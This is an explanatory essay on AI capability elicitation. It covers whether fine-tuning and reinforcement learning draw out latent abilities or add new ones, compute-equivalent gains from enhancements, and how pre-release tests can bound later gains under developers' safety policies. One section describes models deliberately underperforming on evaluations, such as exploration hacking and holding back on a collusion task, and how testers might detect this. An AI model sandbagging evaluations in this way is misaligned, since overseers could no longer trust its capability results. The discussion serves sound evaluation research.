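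A jump from 0.1% to 96% on a benchmark would look like a new ability, but Li and Liu would call it elicitation, because a thousand samples from the base model would probably have contained a success. They reserve creation for behaviour that ordinary sampling can't reliably reach. A long proof, for instance, may need a series of unlikely steps that the model won't complete unless a search program keeps its promising attempts or a tool supplies something it lacks. The name of the training method doesn't show which has happened, since supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create an ability and reinforcement learning may only amplify an existing one.

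Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single way to measure it. Like the elicitation gap, it depends on the budget, so two testers with different budgets can classify the same gain differently and both be right.

### How much did the training data have to supply?

A second proposal measures how much a model learned from its training examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) starts from a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, one person can send that answer to another who has the same model using −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

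Let ℓᵢ be the cost of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and L the average cost of a new answer for the finished model. With n training examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L.

The sum measures how surprising the data was as the model went through it. Subtracting the surprise that remains after training leaves the information the model learned and can use on new cases.

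Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and both start at chance, with a loss of 1 bit per answer. The first already has the ability. It works out what the task is after five examples, and its loss is 0.1 bits per answer from then on, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The second has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 over all 1,000 examples. Its average loss is 0.55 bits, which is 0.45 above its final loss, so its EDL is 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. Both models end up equally accurate, but the second took in a hundred times as much information.

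Donoway and colleagues check the measure with random labels. If a coin toss decides every answer, a model may memorise all 1,000 training answers, but it still needs 1 bit for each new one. Its EDL is therefore 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, however long it trained.

They also argue that one well-chosen example can tell a model which of many rules to apply, and that a yes-or-no label can therefore provide many bits. A surprising label can do this, but on average a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. A worked solution of several hundred words can carry far more. This fits the results with password-locked models, where one written solution was often enough but hundreds of multiple-choice answers were needed. With four options, each of those answers carries at most two bits on average.

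Fine-tuning that draws out an ability a model already has should need few bits of information relative to the improvement, and each further example should add less. When a model has to learn something with many parts, each example may at first add more than the one before, until the model has seen most of the parts. Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments from a companion paper in which teaching a model the underlying skill beforehand, such as multiplication, cut the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The same fine-tuning can therefore add an ability to one model and draw it out of another.

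The formula sets no threshold between the two, and its result depends on the training method as well as the data. So far it covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't settle the most active dispute in this area.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this teaches models to solve new problems. The researchers gave trained models and their base models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems that each model solved at least once. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on maths, programming and visual reasoning. On one maths benchmark, a base model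 with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The trained model solved almost no problems that its base model could not. The base model also found the trained model's solutions quite probable, so it might have written similar ones itself. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models find solutions more efficiently but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning did widen that range.

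Lucky guesses could help a base model catch up. Answers in the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 256 random guesses would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of grade-school problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the model had solved but rarely got right. On AIME, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Luck explains some of the successes but probably not most of them.

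In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same convergence with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, but also a complication. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text, except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. There the hybrid used the trained model's token, which happened at about 4% of positions. These are the percentages of 120 AIME problems solved at least once:

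| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

With one attempt, the hybrid nearly matched the trained model. With 256, it beat the trained model by 6 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It led the base model by a similar margin, but that lead was less certain. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own results with many attempts suggested. The hybrid's answers were also more varied than the trained model's, but Zhang and colleagues don't establish that this explains its lead. They also don't claim that the hybrid found anything that the base model couldn't, since no finite number of samples reveals everything a model could write.

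The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the improvement without any training. Imitating the trained model's other habits by rule was less successful. It often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places in the base model's text, the base model's success rate fell from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned when to stop and check, which a rule about words doesn't capture.

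Another part of the gain from training comes from finishing within the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from, and split each gain into finishing within the limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems the starting model could not. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Yang then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens on the problems where training had helped most at 4,000. Their average score rose from 0.44 to 0.80, above the trained models' 0.68 at 4,000 tokens. Raising the token limit could therefore have produced much of that improvement without any training.

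Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of Yang's four test sets. Yang counted a problem as newly solved if the untrained model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, which is a lenient standard. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five still counted as newly solved after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

Reinforcement learning may add abilities to agents that use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions needed two searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. When the model had 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, reinforcement learning raised the number it solved from 77 to 81, while supervised fine-tuning on the same training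 problems lowered it to 73. On maths problems without tools, the number solved stayed at 84.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can expand what an agent can do, but the evidence is thin. After training, the agent answered five questions it had failed before and failed one it had answered, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also say the training works by shifting the agent towards strategies it already had, which Li and Liu would call elicitation unless those strategies had been practically out of reach.

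Outside help is a clearer way to expand a model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised success rates with one attempt and with 256. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that other researchers expect long enough training on unfamiliar tasks to produce new solutions without outside help. The survey itself argues that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

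For maths, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. But the models compared have at most 32 billion weights, and the result may not hold for the much larger training runs at leading companies.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a model knows the answers but writes them in full sentences, and the grader accepts only a bare number. Fine-tuning on ten examples corrects this, and nearly everyone would call it elicitation. The base model sometimes writes a bare number anyway, so a sampling test would also classify it as elicitation. But suppose the grader also requires a fixed code of 40 random hexadecimal characters after each answer. The base model's odds of producing the code by chance are about 1 in 2¹⁶⁰, so a sampling test would classify it as a new ability. EDL gives a more sensible result, because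 learning the code takes only about 160 bits. EDL can still mislead when the score covers the whole output, because the early gains then come from learning the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

Suppose ten thousand examples teach a model a language that was almost absent from its original training data. The base model can't translate into the language however often it tries, and the examples have to supply a great deal of information. By both tests, training added the ability. Ten thousand is also about the right number of examples for a small vocabulary. If each example teaches one of 1,000 equally common words at random, covering them all takes about 7,500 examples on average.

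EDL understates the gain if the language makes up only 1% of the test, because the finished model's average loss hardly changes, even though someone who needs that language benefits greatly. The same can happen with a dangerous skill, which may be a tiny share of what a general test covers. If the model can already use a closely related language, the sampling test will show that it gets some sentences right and others never, so the same training counts as both elicitation and creation.

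Giving a model a calculator leaves its weights unchanged, so there is no training for EDL to measure. If the model needs a few training examples to learn how to call the calculator, the EDL is tiny and looks like elicitation, even though the calculator does the arithmetic. Under Li and Liu's test, whether the calculator elicits an ability or adds one depends on the problem. The base model can probably multiply two three-digit numbers correctly given enough attempts, so the calculator only makes it more reliable. For two 30-digit numbers, the calculator makes a correct answer reachable for the first time.

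Li and Liu's test treats a database of answers much like the calculator, since both bring in something the model lacked. EDL also gives them similar scores, because learning to send a query takes few bits whatever comes back. Yet a calculator can do sums that nobody has done before, while the database works only for the questions in it. Greenblatt and colleagues' rule against prompts that supply the ability excludes the database for the same reason it excludes the dictionary. But a large reference library also holds answers, and a person who finds the right page and applies it correctly has shown some skill. A tester could isolate that skill by asking questions whose answers can be worked out from the library but aren't stated in it.

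### The cost of reaching the ability

Someone assessing risk may not need to settle whether fine-tuning drew out an ability or added it. Donoway and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in practice because people with few resources can probably draw out a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more data and computation. The distinction is then a rough guide to the resources needed, which an assessor could estimate directly.

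Drawing out an ability isn't always easier than adding one. Li and Liu would count a success that turns up once in a million attempts as elicitation if someone can afford the attempts, but it may be expensive to find and useless to a person who can't recognise it. Unlocking a hidden ability with one demonstration is easy only for someone who has a correct demonstration. Adding an ability can be cheap, since a calculator is free and a stronger model's written solutions may cost little to collect. An assessor would therefore want to know how much money, data, skill and time a given person would need to reach a given score, and whether that person has the weights or only a chat window. For the database, the assessor would also want to know what the person could do without the model, because a model that retrieves answers adds little danger if anyone can look them up directly.

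Whether an ability is latent still matters when a developer chooses safeguards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can prevent an ability only if the model would need that material to learn it. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training. Wallace and colleagues then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, to stop refusing. The two models did about equally well on biology tests.

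## Gains after release and what an earlier test can bound

A developer that tests a model before release has to judge what people will be able to do with it months later, when they may have better prompts, scaffolds, tools and training methods. The developer needs an estimate of how much such techniques usually add to a model's capabilities, and an argument that the test result will still hold once people have them.

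### Converting a gain into training compute

A ten-point rise on a maths test and a ten-point rise on a coding test may be improvements of very different sizes. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore expressed gains from different techniques in a common unit. They studied post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training run. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model of the same family would need compute C′ to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is then

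CEG = C′/C.

Two published scores are sometimes enough to give a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 21 times as many, but Toolformer beat it on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

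In other cases the conversion requires an assumption about how scores rise with compute. One experiment trained a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to maths problems, in two ways. Feedback on every step of a solution produced a score about 8 points higher than feedback on the final answer alone, which had given 52%. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 72% with final-answer feedback, a rise of 20 points. If each extra point always requires the same multiple of compute, then

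CEG ≈ 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Each point corresponds to a factor of about 1.3, so small errors in the scores matter. A 6-point improvement would give a gain of about 5x, and a 10-point improvement would give about 14x.

The assumption can also fail completely. For Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, the same method gave a gain of 1,700 on a hard maths benchmark. The gain rose to 1.2 million when Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. A very large gain may only mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on that test. The measure is meaningless for tasks that no model can do without the enhancement, such as running a chemistry experiment through laboratory equipment.

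### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues divided enhancements into five kinds and took their results from published papers. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
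| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 |
| Choosing a solution | A verifier picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements surveyed in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* had a gain above 5. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, gives a typical range of 5 to 30.

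The one-time compute needed was usually below 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues used an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so fine-tuning with 0.1% as much compute would cost about $50,000. Many companies and some individuals could afford this, although very few could train such a model from scratch. The estimates leave out human labour, which can be substantial. The experiment with step-by-step feedback used 800,000 labelled steps, which would take about 1,100 hours to label at five seconds each.

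These figures describe techniques and models from 2023 and earlier, and they are probably too high, partly because researchers tend to publish results on the tests where their method does best. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting also depends on a large Google model that had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from the same technique when they used data from newer models.

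It is also unclear how enhancements combine. Three enhancements that each have a gain of 10 when used alone would have a total gain of 1,000 if their gains multiplied, but only 40 if the second and third each doubled the running total. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

### What one organisation could add to GPT-4

In 2024 METR measured the gains on a single base model instead of inferring them from papers. It built a series of agents on successive versions of GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. METR had not used these tasks in development and, as far as it knew, neither had OpenAI.

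With a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June 2023 version on 30%. That gain came from OpenAI's further training and was about as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

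The larger gain includes improvements OpenAI made before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, so only part of it came after release. That gain shows that a test of a raw model can predict very poorly what the finished product will do. The smaller gain suggests that outsiders can't easily improve a model much if its developer has already trained it well as an agent.

However, METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, which may have had more room for easy gains because OpenAI may have done less to improve them. METR expected that substantial gains were still possible. The later success of reasoning models suggests that it was right, although their developers used far more training than METR's "modest additional efforts".

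### Forecasting the gains

A test before release would be much more useful if testers could predict how much enhancements will add over the next year or two. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, extended the 2023 survey to estimate how compute-equivalent gains grow over time. They obtained only very rough rates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They recommend experiments that combine several enhancements and measure the result directly on dangerous tasks, because the average gain on ordinary benchmarks may be a poor guide to the gain on a task such as helping with a biological weapon.

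In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of training compute, and whether that ceiling rises as methods improve. They used about 5,000 results from a public leaderboard of open models and tested more than 2,000 other models themselves.

For each of six benchmarks, researchers fitted a curve showing the score that 98% of models with a given training compute fall below. They used this instead of the best score because a single model's result can be a fluke. For example, one model with a billion weights scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, perhaps because it had been trained on the test questions. The next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

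They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held in the next. If nothing had changed, about 2% of the newer models should have scored above it. On four of the six benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning, the share stayed within two percentage points of that. On difficult maths, more of the newer models exceeded the curve, and the ceiling kept rising. The curves also stayed above the best scores of most later models up to March 2026, with maths again the main exception.

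This is encouraging for efforts to bound later gains, but it is far from a forecast for any one model. The leaderboard compares different models of similar cost, and newer ones may have had better training data from the start. All the models were tested with the same software, so the curves leave out the effect of new scaffolds and tools. The 2% of models above the curve may also be the ones that matter for misuse.

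The estimated ceiling rose much faster for a given number of weights than for a given amount of training compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between the start and end of their data, the best reachable score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on the maths benchmark, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. Developers have been training small models on more and more data, which probably explains part of the difference.

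### Has the untapped reserve grown?

Researchers disagree about whether recent models have more unused ability than GPT-4 had at its release. Those who think they do argue that companies move on to the next model before anyone has properly studied the last one. People learned most of what GPT-3 could do by working with it for years after its release, but few researchers now spend years on one model. On this view, testers are unlikely to find in a few weeks what all users and engineers will find in the following three years.

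Others argue that developers now draw out much of this latent capability themselves. Reinforcement learning has brought out the abilities that were easiest to reach, and companies already let their models use a lot of computation on each answer. When GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, one researcher guessed that spending far more on inference might be equivalent to six to twelve months of progress. Another objection is that models often fail on unfamiliar codebases because they reason poorly, which a better scaffold can do little to fix.

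Both sides have evidence, from different kinds of task. The Schema scaffold greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the model had a very large reserve there. On METR's software tasks in 2026, elaborate commercial scaffolds had no clear advantage over simple ones. Developers train their models heavily on software tasks, and the reserve is probably smallest where they have trained most. It may be much larger in work such as running a business or using a graphical interface, where success is harder to check automatically.

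One suggestion is to use this pattern to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, by assuming that with enough effort the model could do as well on messy real-world work as it does on comparable tasks it was trained for. This assumption is usefully conservative, but somebody has to decide which tasks are comparable. It also relies on current methods continuing to work. As models advance, those methods might gradually reveal a smaller share of what the models can do, and testers might not notice.

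### How a test could set an upper bound

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer deciding whether a release is safe also needs an argument that nobody will make the model do much better. One such argument treats the testers as stand-ins for everyone who might later try to improve the model. If those people are no more skilled or better equipped than the testers, and the testers can't get a dangerous result, they probably can't either.

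Let S₀ be the set of setups, budgets and light training that testers tried, and Sₜ the set that users can reach t months later. For a model M, the test gives an upper bound at time t if

max over Sₜ of s(M, H, B) ≤ max over S₀ of s(M, H, B).

Testers only need to have found one combination of scaffold, tools and prompts that works at least as well as the users' best. This makes the argument more practical than it may first appear, since testing one good scaffold can make it unnecessary to test thousands of worse ones.

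Suppose a developer is worried about terrorists who act alone and hires 100 full-time contractors to attempt the same harmful tasks. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists likely to try, and are probably better at working with models. If so, the comparison is fairly convincing.

A test by contractors is less convincing when the model has millions of users. Suppose each of 10,000 hobbyists has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a trick that the contractors missed. If their chances are independent, at least one will almost certainly find it and may publish it. An attacker may also have something the contractors lack, such as specialist knowledge or private data.

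Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy updates that some evaluations under its first safety policy lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk of seriously underestimating capabilities low and says it now tracks such omissions. Both techniques were already public, so any user could have tried them.

Even a thorough test uses substitute tasks, because testers can't have a model carry out a real attack. The developer therefore has to estimate how performance on those tasks relates to the real harm, and an error in that estimate would undermine the bound however skilled the testers were.

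### When training fails to expose poor performance

Fine-tuning brings out a model's best performance only if the training signal penalises anything less. Experiments with password-locked models showed that weak demonstrations do not provide such a signal.

People can partly compensate by working slowly. They might spend a week preparing a demonstration of something an agent does in five minutes. But a person might not think of the best method for a model. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might do worse than one using its own methods.

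Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that deliberately avoided the most promising approaches would never receive a reward for them. This is called exploration hacking. Testers who know of such an approach can counter exploration hacking by telling the model to try it and checking that it does.

A model could also hold back on only one kind of task. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and use the other five for the final test. If the model holds back only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, there is an even chance that this task falls in the final test. In that case, training would not have corrected the behaviour, and the low score would look like inability.

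If such a model held back on many tasks, ordinary training would be more likely to remove the habit. If it held back on only a few, its unusual failures might stand out, unless nobody knew what performance to expect on those tasks. The training signal is usually adequate to correct ordinary failures, such as refusing to answer or using the wrong format, and removing refusals takes very few examples.

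### When conditions change

The argument also requires that the set of things users can do with the model stay the same, which it rarely does for long. Token prices fall, new tools appear, and people publish better scaffolds and training methods. Each of these can enlarge Sₜ without changing the test result, which depends on S₀. Even a developer that hires enough people to outmatch a small group of attackers can't expect them to find in one month everything that machine-learning researchers will discover in the next three years.

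Some gains that appear after release come from methods that were already available when the model was first tested. OpenAI's products already used the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, so testing with them would have shown the higher score from the start. But a tester who followed the best known methods in 2020 would not have tried chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-3, because nobody had published it.

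This difference matters when using past surprises to predict the size of future ones. If most past surprises came from methods that already existed, careful testers could expect far fewer in future. The ARC-AGI-3 results mostly fit this pattern, but they cover only one benchmark over less than a year. Entirely new methods are probably rarer but more important.

A developer can still apply the argument to short periods by testing the model against the methods available now, assuming that little will change for a few months, and then testing again. When a better scaffold becomes public, the testers can use it too, so they keep pace with most attackers. The new result then replaces the old one, which is no longer valid.

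Between tests, the developer needs a margin. Suppose the best score that users can reach rises by at most g points a month, the developer tests every k months, and it needs d months to complete a test and act on it. The margin m then has to satisfy

m ≥ g(k + d).

If g is 2, k is 6 and d is 1, the margin has to be at least 14 points. The developer would have to add protections once the model came within 14 points of the dangerous level.

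The weak point is g, because improvements often come in jumps. A single new technique can use up the whole margin in a day. If a new technique is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests six months apart, people will have had it for an average of three months when the next test begins.

### What people can extract and what a model may do

Comparing testers with users bounds what people can get out of a model, but not what the model itself might do when it meets unfamiliar inputs. Even if a hundred contractors cannot make a model help with sabotage, it could behave differently after a month of work inside a company, with access to years of internal email that no tester gave it.

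The developer can bound what people can do by comparing their skill, time and money with those of its testers. It also needs evidence that the model's behaviour in the test resembles its behaviour in deployment in order to bound what the model may do. A stronger team helps provide that evidence only indirectly. The developer might check whether the model can recognise a test and plan how to underperform on it, or whether its scores depart suspiciously from the usual pattern. The developer might also train the model on the dangerous task to see whether a hidden ability emerges.

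Researchers can test such methods on models they have built to underperform, but these trials can only show that a method restores performance to a level the researchers already knew about. If nobody has ever seen a model use an ability, there is no known level to aim for. For example, an agent might be able to learn from experience over a month because it extended what it learned in tasks lasting days. Testers might have no practical way to bring out this ability by training the agent on month-long tasks.

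### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound, and leave a safety buffer so that protections begin before a model reaches a dangerous level. A lenient rule for passing can provide this buffer. They cite a 2023 Anthropic procedure that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of attempts, and the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

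Anthropic's first safety policy also called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as extra computation. In the 2023 estimates, many single enhancements had a compute-equivalent gain above 5 and some exceeded 20, so this buffer may have been too small. The comparison is rough because an enhancement may help with only one kind of task, but one aimed at a dangerous skill could still use up the whole buffer.

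Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. One set of its evaluations had not been designed to establish the buffer, and the company said that its methods could not give such predictions confidently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The figure was probably arbitrary, but without one, outsiders have more difficulty checking whether a developer's buffer is large enough.

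### Retesting and the companies' rules

Anthropic's rules on repeating its assessments have changed as follows.

| Policy | When Anthropic reassesses | Allowance for later gains |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | Every three months | Sixfold buffer in effective compute |
| Version 2.2, 2025 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of new elicitation methods | The model must be unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances |
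| Version 3.4, 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra reports in some cases | No fixed buffer |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) dealt most directly with later enhancements, and it covered existing models as well as new ones. The test was whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The policy used calendar time to track how new methods accumulated because Anthropic had no better metric. If Anthropic found a powerful technique in the first month, it could therefore wait five more before the policy required a full assessment, although the officer responsible for the policy could order one sooner.

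More frequent testing is not always better, because a poor test every three months could easily miss more than a good test every six. Under its earlier three-month rule, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It moved to a six-month interval partly to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic's current policy requires Risk Reports that cover all publicly deployed models and include evidence about their capabilities. The policy mentions elicitation only in its record of past changes. It requires an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new scaffold that makes an already released model much more capable does not trigger this analysis, so Anthropic could leave that gain until the next regular report.

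OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and combines automated evaluations with less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". OpenAI therefore still has to judge how much more capable the model might be than its tests show.

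In May, OpenAI (2026) also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment, and may draw on monitoring and outside research. This wording allows OpenAI to respond to a new scaffold or a fall in prices, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

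The European code ties elicitation to the abilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model, both of which can change after release. A developer that took the standard seriously would have to revise its tests when misusers gained a better tool, or when it turned a chat model into an agent that runs for days. The developer would know about the second change in advance and could retest before making it, which is more reliable than waiting for a scheduled test.

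### Hosted models and open weights

Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict fine-tuning, limit each customer's use, watch for dangerous requests and withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer with good monitoring may need a smaller safety buffer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that small incidents of biological, chemical and cyber misuse will probably occur, and people will notice them, before large ones.

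That reasoning is plausible for harms that build up gradually, but less so for a single serious attack. Monitoring is also incomplete, because customers build scaffolds on their own computers and the developer sees only the requests those scaffolds send. A customer could divide a harmful project into requests that look harmless separately, or use several companies' models for different parts.

A developer that releases the weights gives up most of these controls. It can publish a new warning or a safer version, but it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, and anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them in private. The bound would have to hold for every value of t, even against methods that nobody has invented yet. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release was a serious attempt to find out what a well-funded attacker could do in 2025, but it could not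 cover what attackers will be able to do with the same weights in 2030.

Theft of a model's weights has nearly the same effect as an open release, so whether a hosted model's test results still hold depends partly on the developer's security. Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers of dangerous models make a strong case that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Rules that apply only to large training runs would miss the problem, because improving existing weights can take so little compute.

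A developer releasing open weights would ideally know the most that enhancements could ever add, but nobody has established that limit. The estimates by Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains on knowledge tests come closer to having a limit than gains in maths do, but a model that lacks knowledge can look things up if someone gives it a search tool. A developer considering an open release therefore has to leave a larger margin than it would for the same model on its own servers, and get the decision right the first time.

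## The options an agent represents and the options open to it

Testers can underestimate a model because they lacked a good scaffold, a large enough budget or a technique that nobody had yet published. The agent can also misjudge its own options. It chooses what to do based on which actions it represents as available and what it expects them to lead to, and this representation may leave out actions it can take, include ones it can't, or be out of date.

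The testers and the agent can each be wrong about what the system can do while the other is right. In the invented coding example, the testers reported that the model solved 40% of tasks, but it could solve 67% with a better setup and a larger budget. Suppose a customer runs the better setup, describes it to the agent and asks what share of the tasks it will solve. If the agent answers 67%, it is right and the testers' figure is too low for this use. If the testers had instead used the better setup and reported 67%, but the agent expected to solve 95%, the testers' figure would be right and the agent's too high.

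### Skill and opportunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court keeps her general ability to serve. She lacks the specific ability, which also requires a racquet, a ball and a place to stand, so serving is not an option for her.

A language model's weights are something like the pianist's training, and its setup is something like the piano. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) uses an example to show that even a general ability depends on conditions. Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one song, and Margot can do it with any music. Without music, both keep their general ability but neither can use it. Margot's ability still covers far more situations than Marvin's. The coding model SWE-Lego resembles Marvin because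 it did well in the scaffold used for its training and very badly in one that could not read its tool calls.

Someone who rolls a six was able to do so, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple sense of ability, but had no control over the result. Similarly, anyone can press the digits that open a safe, but a person who doesn't know the code can't open the safe at will.

### Options one has and options one believes in

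Decision theorists rank actions by expected utility. If an action A could lead to outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) · U(Oᵢ),

where P is the probability that the person assigns to each outcome if A is performed, and U is the outcome's value to that person. The formula leaves open which actions belong on the list. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that "someone cured cancer two weeks ago" would have a very high expected utility, but nobody can now bring it about.

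Hedden objects to the obvious view that a person's options are whatever they can in fact do. In his example, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to wade across, but she seriously doubts that she is. If her options are the things she can do, then according to the theory she should cross, because getting across is the best of them. Hedden thinks this is bad advice for someone who has no way of knowing that she would make it.

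The formula also leaves out the danger, because P(Oᵢ | A) is conditional on Jane getting across and so gives being swept away a probability of zero. Suppose getting across is worth 10, turning back 0 and being swept away −50. Crossing has an expected utility of 10. But if Jane thinks she has a 60% chance of getting across, deciding to try has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14.

Another answer is to list whatever Jane believes she can do. But if she is wrongly convinced that she can cross, the theory recommends something impossible. Suppose the list includes only what she knows she can do, and that a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires faces a creek too strong for her to cross. Jane would have an option that her twin lacks, although neither could tell which of the two she was. Hedden concludes that a person's options are decisions, such as the decision to try to cross,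 which Jane and her twin can both make.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies that even a decision depends on the outside world, because making one takes a moment and an exact double of Jane might be hit by a bus before she finished. If people can only have options that they are able to carry out, and exact mental doubles always have the same options, then nobody ever has any. Koon keeps the requirement that people be able to carry out their options, but rejects the claim that doubles always share them. On this view, a person can have an option without believing they have it, or believe in an option that does not exist. Koon suggests treating options as combinations of very small movements of the body or mind, which people are seldom wrong about. Hedden later dropped the requirement that people believe they can do whatever counts as their option, because it left decision theory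 with no good way to handle someone who is merely unsure whether they can do something.

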